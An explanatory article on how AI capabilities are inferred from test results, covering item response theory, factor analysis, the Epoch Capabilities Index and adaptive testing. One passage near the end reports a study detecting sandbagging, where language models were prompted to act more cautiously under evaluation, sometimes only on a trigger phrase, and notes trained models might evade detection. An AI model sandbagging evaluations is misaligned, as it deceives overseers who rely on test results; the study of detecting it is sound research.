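# Population-level and individual-level inference about AI capabilities

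## What is the difference between ranking a system and establishing what it can do?

Population-level inference and individual-level inference are two ways to infer what an AI system can do from its test results. Population-level inference analyzes the results of many systems together, so the estimate for each system depends on the others. AI researchers took it from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with mental tests. Individual-level inference (some papers say "non-populational") uses one system's results together with a description of what each test question required. It is closer to research on animal cognition, where subjects are scarce and a scientist may have to draw conclusions about a single animal.

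People need a ranking to tell whether one system is better than another. To tell whether a system can do the work, they need a statement about the system itself, which should hold whatever its competitors are like. The usual test score, a percentage of right answers, is a poor guide to either question, though people commonly read it as an answer to both.

### The basic terms

An *item* is a test question or task instance. *Performance* is the share of items a system gets right, so it depends on both the system and the choice of items. A *capability* is a property of the system alone. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a latent, monotonic property that explains and predicts success across tasks. A latent property, or *latent variable*, is one that researchers infer from a pattern of results rather than observe directly, much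 as a bank infers creditworthiness from years of repayments. "Monotonic" means that having more of the capability never makes success less likely.

*Demand* is how much of a capability an item requires, stated as a level on a scale. Kozzy Voudouris, in a blog post for a Cambridge research centre on AI, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads with different numbers of bends and in different amounts of fog. Bends and fog are separate demands, and a car that handles one well may handle the other badly.

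Most test items require several abilities at once, so a single success or failure is hard to interpret. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, points out that an ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability but also other abilities, so a crash does not show which one was missing.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems, A and B, take a test of thirty items, ten at each of three demand levels for logical reasoning.

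| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 18 of 30 |

Both score 60%, and a leaderboard would show a tie. Now add ten items at level 4.

System A has answered four fewer items correctly at each step up in level, so it should get almost none of the new ones right. A straight line through its results would go below zero. Test theorists usually fit an S-shaped logistic curve instead, which stays between 0 and 100%. Fitted to A's answers, the curve gives a success rate of about 2% at level 4 and crosses 50% at roughly level 2.3. That crossing point is a reasonable summary of A's logical reasoning on this scale, because A mostly succeeds on items below it and mostly fails on items above it.

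The same curve fitted to B is a flat line at 60%. It predicts that B will answer six out of ten questions correctly at level 4 and every level above it, which is not credible. The line never crosses 50%, so it gives no capability level for B. B's results do suggest that something other than logical difficulty causes its failures, at least up to level 3.

One candidate is the length of the items. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes how test designers make items harder by bundling many small tasks into one, such as ten simple additions that must all be correct. The reasoning required stays the same, but the chance of at least one mistake grows. If every item in the invented test had ten steps, and B got each step right 95% of the time, B would complete 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the items at every level.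 Its results at level 4 would then depend on how long the new items were. If they had twenty steps each, B would complete about 36% of them, however hard the logic. B's limit in logical reasoning could still lie anywhere above level 3.

Ten items per level is little evidence, though. At 95% confidence, six correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A's fall from ten to two is too steep to be due to chance, but B's true success rate could still change moderately across levels even though its scores are flat. Using more items would reduce this uncertainty, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that an evaluator can give one AI system thousands of items, which is rarely feasible with people.

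### What an average leaves out

An average loses this information by construction. Hernández-Orallo treats average performance as a weighted sum, which for a test of n items comes to

$$\text{average} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

where r₁ is the system's expected result on the first item ("expected" because a system may answer differently on different tries), w₁ is the weight of that item in the total, and so on for the other items. The weights add up to 1. Nothing about the system determines them. Whoever puts the test together does.

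Changing the number of items at each level can reverse the ranking, even if neither system changes. With twenty items at level 1 and five at each of the other levels, A would be expected to get 24 of 30 and B still 18. With twenty items at level 3 and five at each of the others, A would be expected to get 12 and B again 18.

Real evaluations have the same weakness. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) discusses a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and about lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. If the same program were tested only on light-skinned faces, its accuracy would be much higher without any improvement in the program. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition.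 Zhou and colleagues similarly object that this score doesn't distinguish the model's chance of solving a very easy AIME problem from its chance of solving a very hard one.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains its approach by comparison with the high jump. If an athlete reliably clears two metres and reliably fails above that, we can predict that they will fail at three. If we know only that the athlete has cleared 85% of their jumps, we can predict very little, because we don't know where the bars were. An athlete who never tries anything above a metre and a half could have a high success rate. Real capabilities have less sharply defined limits, as A's results show, but we still need to know how difficult the tasks were to interpret a record of successes.

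### Standing and requirement

Medals are a third way to describe the athlete. A gold medal shows that nobody else in the competition jumped higher, but the same jump might win a school sports day and come last at the Olympics. A medal is a *norm-referenced* result because it compares the athlete with others, whereas the two metres are *criterion-referenced* because they compare the athlete with a fixed requirement. The same terms apply to AI tests. A chapter by Anthony Cohn, published by the OECD, includes a scheme for describing these tests, with a separate entry for whether a test reports results in absolute terms or relative to a reference such as human performance.

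IQ is the best-known norm-referenced score. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 115 places someone above about 84% of adults, but it doesn't show which particular problems they can solve. Item difficulty is also relative, because, as Hernández-Orallo explains, it is based on the percentage of people who solve each item rather than on properties of the item itself.

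We know a good deal about what adults with average IQs can do, so we can expect many other things of a person who gets an average score. Those expectations can be badly wrong when the test-taker comes from outside that population. Hernández-Orallo describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003. It averaged about 96 across a dozen IQ tests, close to the human mean, because they had programmed it for particular types of question they had seen in advance. Sanghi and Dowe themselves insisted that it was not intelligent.

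Memory span is a simple criterion-referenced measure. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, give the example of counting how many two-digit numbers a person can remember. Someone with a span of five still has a span of five if everyone else's memory improves. However, scores on different scales of this kind cannot be compared directly. We cannot say whether a span of five is better or worse than level 3 on a reasoning scale until someone relates both to a common reference. Romero and colleagues use the human population as that reference. They start from fixed descriptions of what items require, then estimate how many people in the world could meet each level.

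Their work also shows that the distinction between norm- and criterion-referencing, which concerns what a score means, is separate from the distinction between population-level and individual-level inference, which concerns what data the estimate comes from. The two usually go together, since a method that compares systems with one another naturally produces a ranking. But a researcher can estimate one system's level from its own answers and then report how many people would reach the same level.

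### How the contrast entered AI evaluation

Hernández-Orallo's 2017 journal paper, revised from a 2014 summer-school lecture, argued that specialised systems call for *task-oriented* evaluation and general ones for *ability-oriented* evaluation. A chess program has one job, so the natural test is to have it play chess. But no list of tasks can cover the future work of an assistant that users will adapt to jobs its designers never thought of, so the evaluator has to find out which abilities it would bring to new tasks. Hernández-Orallo admitted that methods for doing so were at a very early stage. There had also been little demand for them, because there were hardly any general systems to test.

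A 2023 article in *Science* by Burnell and colleagues pointed out that even researchers who wanted to examine the results behind average scores usually couldn't. It cited a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break results down by the features of test items that affect success, to build tests that vary those features systematically, and to publish the result on every item along with the item's annotations. They conceded that annotation is laborious and that dividing data finely can produce patterns that are only noise, and they advised choosing the important features in advance where possible. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a later position paper, also calls for open results and offers an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items.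 Such records help with both individual-level and population-level inference, because population-level models also require data on which system got which item right.

Also in 2023, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues contrasted the two kinds of inference directly in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Standard psychometric tools need data from many test-takers. Item response theory, for example, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together, so adding new systems can alter the estimate for an old one. Burden and colleagues instead used measurement layouts, networks that link the demands of items to the capabilities of a single system. Because this method does not draw on data from other systems, the evaluator needs more items and more variety among them, and must know what each item demands.

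That last requirement long kept the approach small-scale, because experts had to annotate the items by hand. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say language models have changed this, because a model can now use a written description of the demand levels to annotate thousands of items cheaply.

### Who needs which answer

A buyer choosing among systems mostly needs a ranking. If the test items are a fair sample of the buyer's own work, the average score is the right number to use, and Burnell and colleagues grant that averages make simple comparisons easy. But the average can mislead a buyer whose work differs from the test. Systems A and B are tied on the published score, yet a buyer with mostly level-1 problems should take A, and one with mostly level-3 problems should take B.

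Tracking progress requires a fixed scale. A list of contest winners doesn't show whether this year's winner is better than last year's. Hernández-Orallo suggested keeping earlier participants in later contests so that chess-style ratings could link one year to the next, but recognised that newcomers might then specialise in beating old opponents. Fixed demand scales avoid this problem. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists as an advantage of these scales that a model's scores stay the same when other models are added to the evaluation. The post contrasts this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model.

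A ranking is little help in deciding whether to use a particular system for a particular job, because it doesn't show which systems, if any, are good enough. Burnell and colleagues mention an AI system that was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital considering letting the system work alone would want to know about those missed cancers before its average performance.

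The decision requires comparing the demands of the job with the capabilities of the system. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, facing an item that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because it has 2 on the second ability and needs 4, and its strength on the third ability doesn't make up for that.

Prunty and colleagues argue that predictable failure matters more here than a high score, since an organisation can plan around failures it can predict. A weaker system that fails only on identifiable kinds of task may be easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails at random. However, their method does not settle the final decision, because they asked 410 employees how important each capability was to their work, not what minimum level the work required. A system can therefore be rated well suited to a role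 and still lack what one of the role's duties requires, so Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which uses to pilot.

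## How do psychometric models estimate one system's ability from many systems' answers?

Psychometric models start from a table with one row for each system and one column for each item. Each cell contains 1 if the system got the item right and 0 if it got it wrong. For example, *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a table from a public leaderboard with 4,416 language models and 21,176 questions.

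A system's percentage score is the share of items it solved, and the share of systems that solved an item gives a rough idea of how hard the item is. But the percentage score depends on the choice of items, and an item that only weak systems have tried will look harder than it is. *Item response theory* (IRT) deals with both problems by estimating systems' abilities and items' difficulties together. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch set out its simplest version in a 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests.

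### The chance of a right answer

Rasch's version, also known as the one-parameter logistic model, gives the probability that a system will solve an item:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is the constant 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. A system with ability 1 has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, on an item of difficulty 0, and 0.12 on an item of difficulty 3.

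IRT infers an item's difficulty, b, entirely from which systems solved it, so difficulty is not the same as what the item demands. A question about an obscure footballer and a long logic puzzle can have the same difficulty, and the formula wouldn't show that they demand different things.

Items also differ in how well they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a number for this, the item's *discrimination*, a:

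$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

When discrimination is 1, this formula is the same as Rasch's, so the answer in the example is still 0.73. The table shows the effect of other discrimination values on an item of difficulty 0.

| Discrimination | System with ability −1 | System with ability 0 | System with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
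| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

A right answer on the bottom item is good evidence that a system has high ability, but a right answer on the top item is weak evidence because systems with low ability often get it right too.

In IRT, plotting these probabilities against system ability gives an S-shaped curve for each item. The logistic curve fitted to system A in the earlier example has the same shape, but it describes a single system, and its horizontal axis is item demand.

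The choice between the two formulas affects whether a percentage score is a good summary. Under Rasch's formula, the number of right answers contains all the test's information about a system's ability, so it doesn't matter which items the system got right. Under the two-parameter formula, a right answer should count in proportion to the item's discrimination. Some followers of Rasch would discard items that discriminate unequally because they think those items don't measure the same thing. Most other psychometricians keep them and model the differences.

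Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks they studied. They chose the two-parameter formula, though Rasch's scored better on seven of the eight by one statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily.

### Estimating everything at once

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, but if we knew one, we could easily estimate the other. Suppose we knew that three items had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1, and a system solved two of them. The best estimate of its ability is the value at which we would expect exactly two right answers. That value is 0.8, where the probabilities of solving the three items are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which sum to 2.

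If the difficulties were 0, 1 and 2 instead, the same two right answers would give an ability of 1.8. So the system's estimated ability depends on the difficulties, which depend on how other systems answered.

Conversely, if we knew the abilities of all the systems, we could find an item's difficulty by finding the value at which the expected number of successes on it equals the actual number. The simplest procedure starts from rough guesses of the difficulties, estimates the abilities from them, re-estimates the difficulties from those abilities, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of values that makes the observed table of answers most probable.

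Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a variant called marginal maximum likelihood. It first estimates the items' parameters by averaging over the abilities that systems might have, then fixes those parameters and estimates each system's ability from its answers.

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate in some extreme cases. If a system solves every item, a higher ability always fits its answers better. Similarly, if every strong system solves an item and every weak one fails it, a higher discrimination always fits better. Perfect splits like this are more likely to occur by chance when there are few systems. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, while AI evaluations tend to have many items and few systems.

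The usual remedy is a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible that pulls extreme estimates towards more ordinary ones. To test whether this helped, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided their language models into two halves and estimated the items' parameters separately in each. They picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half and checked them in the second. Without priors, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%, so part of their high estimated discrimination in the first half was still due to chance.

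### Setting the zero and the unit

The scale that results has no natural zero. If we add 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the system with ability 1 moves to 101 and the item of difficulty 0 moves to 100. The difference is still 1 and the probability still 0.73:

$$(\theta + 100) - (b + 100) = \theta - b$$

The same holds for every other system and item, so no set of answers, however large, could show which version of the scale is correct. The unit is arbitrary too, because multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all discriminations by 10 leaves every prediction the same.

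Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by choosing an *anchor*, much as Anders Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water to fix a temperature scale. A common choice is to set the average ability of the tested systems to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of those particular systems. Other possible anchors include a particular benchmark or a pair of well-known systems.

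However the scale is anchored, an ability estimate also gives that particular system's predicted chance of success on every item in the table. These predictions extend to new items only once enough other systems have answered them or someone has another way to estimate their difficulty.

### More than one ability

A single ability per system implies that stronger systems have the better chance on every item that discriminates in the normal direction. This is often false, since one system may be better at mathematics and another at translation. *Factor analysis* allows for several abilities. In its basic form, it treats a system's score on test j as a weighted sum:

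$$X_j = \lambda_{j1}F_1 + \lambda_{j2}F_2 + \dots + \lambda_{jK}F_K + \epsilon_j$$

Each F is a *factor*, a latent variable on which systems differ. Each λ (lambda) is a *loading*, which shows how strongly the test score depends on that factor. The last term, ε, covers whatever is specific to the test, including chance.

Suppose a test of mathematical word problems has a loading of 0.6 on mathematics and 0.5 on language. A system one standard deviation above average in mathematics and one below in language would have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1 standard deviations above average. Because the model adds the terms, strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another.

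The loadings come from correlations between tests. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor and share nothing else, their scores will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, across systems. Factor analysis works backwards from a table of such correlations to loadings that could have produced them. It can't do this with one system, because calculating a correlation between two tests requires scores from several systems that took both.

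Factor analysis and IRT are closely related. Multiplying out a(θ − b) in the two-parameter formula gives aθ − ab, so the discrimination a is the item's loading on a single factor. Truong and Koyejo give a version of the formula for right-or-wrong answers that has several factors.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the two methods in sequence. They collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. Five of these test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three test whether it refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, how it handles health questions where harm depends on context, and whether it avoids common falsehoods. The researchers estimated one ability per model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data.

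One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Their statistical criteria gave conflicting results on whether the third was needed, so they regard only the existence of at least two factors as firmly established. They also warn that the names summarise which benchmark scores vary together, and that nobody has yet validated them as properties of the models.

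The first factor looks more like a tendency to refuse than a capability. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, the test of answering harmless ones. A model can score higher on the first two by refusing more of everything, which lowers its score on the third. In IRT, both tendencies and capabilities count as "ability", because the term covers whatever makes the rewarded answer more likely.

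### Comparing systems that took different tests

Evaluators rarely give old and new systems the same tests. A benchmark that was hard in 2023 may be too easy to be worth running on a newer system, and early systems would score close to zero on the hardest current benchmarks. Pooling results from many systems still lets evaluators compare old and new ones, if enough systems have taken more than one test.

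The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They apply the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the capability of AI model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope. The score is the model's percentage on the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The slope depends on how varied the problems are. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise quickly once models reach that level, so the slope is steep.

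Some results from Epoch AI for an early edition of the index show how the benchmarks connect. GSM8K has school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has problems that range up to research level.

| AI model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
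| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3 (high) | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common here, but GPT-4 was tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. It scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so the second benchmark is far harder. GPT-5 scored 87% on the harder one, which places it well above GPT-4, and GPT-4 is well above Llama 2-7B. This reasoning assumes that both benchmarks measure the same capability.

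Ho and colleagues applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out models with three or fewer scores. A computer usually took a few seconds to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing the scores.

The scale is anchored to WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common-sense reasoning, which is assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Epoch AI's public index uses different anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI describes the absolute values as meaningless by themselves, but suggests interpreting them by converting them into expected scores on particular benchmarks or comparing them with METR's time horizon, which measures how long people need for the tasks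 that an AI system can complete. When the index was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

The result depends on which scores are available. Developers may publish only flattering ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Almost every model scores near zero on the hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their estimates of these benchmarks' difficulty are probably too high.

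A single number also fits some models badly. In Epoch AI's early data, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model, had an index value of 104 and solved 66% of GSM8K. Llama 2-13B had almost the same value, 105, but solved 34%. Ho and colleagues found similar gaps among leading models. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

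Epoch AI now publishes separate values for some domains. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics value of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general value of 160. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general value of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general value, 164, but a higher software engineering value, 167. A company that chose a programming assistant by general value would therefore have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

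Epoch AI's general index, built from 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026, switched to a Bayesian method that autumn. This method estimates how probable different values are instead of looking for a single best one. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record index value of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had risen to 169. Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The 72% figure is weak evidence for ranking Astra above Opus 5.5, which readers could not have learned from the two models' index values alone.

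### Asking fewer questions

Once researchers have estimated the difficulty and discrimination of a large set of items, they can measure a new system with only a few of them. Some items are much more useful for this than others. IRT measures an item's usefulness by its *Fisher information*, which under the two-parameter formula is

$$I = a^2 P (1 - P)$$

where P is the system's chance of solving the item. Information is highest when P is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. An item with a discrimination of 2 and an even chance of success has an information of 1. An item with a discrimination of 1 that the system would solve 95% of the time has an information of about 0.05. We would need about 21 items of the second kind to learn as much about the system's ability as we would from one of the first.

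Researchers can use psychometric models to choose a short, fixed test for all systems. In 2025, Kipnis and colleagues cut six capability benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 items, according to a forum post by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026).

Another method is *adaptive testing*, which chooses each item based on the answers so far. The program starts with a rough estimate of the system's ability, presents the item that is most informative at that level, then updates the estimate and repeats. Strong systems soon get harder items than weak systems do. Hofmann and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2025 under the name Fluid Benchmarking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the savings as similar to those from shortened tests.

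Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both methods on the safety benchmarks. They estimated the items' parameters using three quarters of the models and tested the short versions on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to reproduce the ranking with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94, using 97% to 99% fewer items.

Much of this saving comes from asking fewer questions, however they are chosen. On those three benchmarks, the ten adaptive items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. The fixed tests, with 25 items for each factor, had 24% less error than random tests of the same length for refusal strictness and 15% less for truthfulness, but only 3% less for contextual harm.

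Calibration also costs money. In this case it took up to a million answers, so the method saves money only if evaluators then test many more systems or test the same ones repeatedly, for example during training. A short test can at best reproduce the result of the full benchmark, so if the benchmark is a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use, the short test will be too.

Selecting items for efficiency also discards evidence about individual systems. Before fitting their psychometric models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all the language models got the same result, because those items can't help tell the language models apart. But an item that every system solves is still evidence of what each one can do, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a system reliably handles easy cases needs to keep such items.

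### Finding faulty items and suspicious answers

Pooled results can also reveal problems with test items that one system's answers can't. When a single system fails an item, the item may be too hard for it or the answer key may be wrong. A wrong key becomes a serious possibility if the strongest systems all fail the item while weak ones succeed. The two-parameter model would give such an item a negative discrimination, which is a sign that the test designer should check it.

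Some versions of IRT have further parameters that help with this. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a four-parameter formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (d - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The guessing rate, c, is the chance of success for a system with almost no ability, which would be about 25% on a question with four options. With that guessing rate, the system in the first example would have a success probability of 0.80 instead of 0.73. The other new parameter, d, which the researchers call feasibility, is the highest success rate that even a very able system could reach. A low d may mean that the question is ambiguous or that its answer key is wrong.

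Zhou, Huang and colleagues estimated these parameters for 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks. They concluded that many items were too easy to separate the best models, and that many showed signs of *contamination*, meaning that models had probably seen them in training. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two hard science benchmarks, had the lowest feasibility. But the study used only 12 language models, so each item's four parameters are estimated from at most 12 answers. This makes it hard to distinguish an item that no system could solve from one that was merely too hard for those 12. The estimates are better suited to choosing items for a person to check than to deciding which items to delete.

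IRT can also flag unusual systems, not just unusual items. It predicts which items a system of a given ability should pass, so a system that fails many easy items and passes many hard ones stands out even if its total score is ordinary. In human exams, this pattern can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method to look for *sandbagging*, where a system deliberately behaves differently under evaluation. They told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, the method caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was more cautious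 on every item, because a uniformly cautious model looks just like a normal model with a different ability.

To catch those, the researchers compared each model's new ability estimate with its earlier one, using a 40-item test, and detected 84% of them. The models were following a prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

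## What happens to a system's score when the systems it is compared with change?

Suppose we test three systems and estimate their abilities at −1, 0 and 1. Standardising these values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives the third system a score of 1.22. Two stronger systems then come out, with abilities of 2 and 3, and we standardise again using all five.

| System | Ability | Score among three | Score among five |
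|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −1.22 | −1.41 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Third | 1 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | – | 0.71 |
| Fifth | 3 | – | 1.41 |

The third system has dropped from 1.22 to 0, although none of its answers changed.

### Linking two scales

This drop is harmless because the items' difficulties move in the same way. An item of difficulty 1 is at 1.22 on the first standardised scale and at 0 on the second, so the third system has an even chance of solving it on both scales.

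Psychometricians convert between two such scales by *linking* them through items that both groups have answered. Suppose two shared items have difficulties of 0 and 1.22 on the first scale, and −0.71 and 0 on the second. The gap between them is 1.73 times as large on the first scale, which gives the conversion

$$\text{first-scale score} = 1.73 \times \text{second-scale score} + 1.22$$

This returns the third system to 1.22 and puts the two new ones at 2.45 and 3.67.

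The Epoch Capabilities Index anchors its scale to two particular models, so a new record doesn't lower every older model's score. Scores can still change. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 166 to 169 could have come from new results for Astra, Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian method, or new results for other models, because those affect the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks Astra took.

The index's formula shows how one model's results can affect another's estimate. A model that scores 10% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 has a capability 2.2 below the benchmark's difficulty. If the estimated difficulty is 5, the model's estimated capability is 2.8. If newer models then do better on the benchmark than expected and the estimated difficulty falls to 4, the older model's estimate falls to 1.8, even though its score is still 10%. If every other benchmark and model also moved down by 1, this would just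 be another shift of the scale. If only this benchmark moved, models that had taken it would fall relative to models that hadn't.

### When the order changes

A change in the items' discriminations can change the order of the scores. Linking can't undo this, because it stretches and shifts all scores in the same way. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates under IRT if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

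Suppose a test has one algebra item with a discrimination of 2 and one trivia item with a discrimination of 0.5, both of difficulty 0. A system that solves only the algebra item gets an estimated ability of 0.86, and a system that solves only the trivia item gets −0.86. Swapping the two discriminations would also swap the two ability estimates.

A swap like this can happen when a model that assumes a single ability is fitted to items that test several. The fitted "ability" then mostly reflects whatever the tested systems differ in most. In a group that differs mainly in mathematics, the algebra item separates high scorers from low scorers well. If a later group is uniformly good at mathematics but varies in factual knowledge, the trivia item may separate them better. The same two sets of answers could then be ranked in opposite orders, depending on which group was used to fit the model.

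The number of factors can change too, because it depends on the group as well as the tests. Among children aged five to fifteen, running speed and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, and a factor analysis would attribute them largely to one factor. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation might almost disappear, and one factor would no longer account for both.

### The Rasch reply

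Followers of Rasch have an answer to this, which is that comparisons between items don't depend on who takes the test if Rasch's model fits. They call this property *specific objectivity*. Under the model, a system's odds of solving an item (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are e to the power of θ − b. For one system and two items,

$$\frac{\text{odds on item 1}}{\text{odds on item 2}} = \frac{e^{\theta - b_1}}{e^{\theta - b_2}} = e^{b_2 - b_1}$$

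The system's ability, θ, cancels out of the ratio. If the items have difficulties of 0 and 1, the ratio is 2.72 for every system. Among systems that solve exactly one of the two, about 73% will solve the easier one, whether the systems are weak or strong. Testing more systems makes the estimate more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

The same algebra shows that comparisons between systems don't depend on the choice of items. Teaching material from the Stanford AIMS Lab gives these properties as reasons for the Rasch model's special status as "the measurement model".

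The cancellation requires equal discriminations. Consider two items of difficulty 0 with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A system with an ability of 1 has success probabilities of 0.88 and 0.62, so the first item is easier for it. For a system with an ability of −1, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.38, so the second item is easier. Which item is easier therefore depends on the system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a tenfold range of discriminations in safety benchmarks, which is far from the equality that Rasch's model requires.

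The two-parameter model offers a weaker guarantee. If it fits the data, any group of systems should yield the same difficulties and discriminations after linking, apart from sampling error. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommended IRT partly because it allows direct comparisons between systems that took different items. But these comparisons assume that an item relates to ability in the same way for every system, and developers can break that assumption through training. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) cite MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's average without making it more generally intelligent.

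Some followers of Rasch would discard the items that don't fit his model. This might make comparisons more stable, but it might also leave out some of what the evaluator wanted to measure.

### How many systems are enough?

Even a correct model gives unstable estimates when there are too few systems. Researchers can measure this by choosing true abilities and difficulties, simulating answers from them, and checking whether the software recovers the chosen values.

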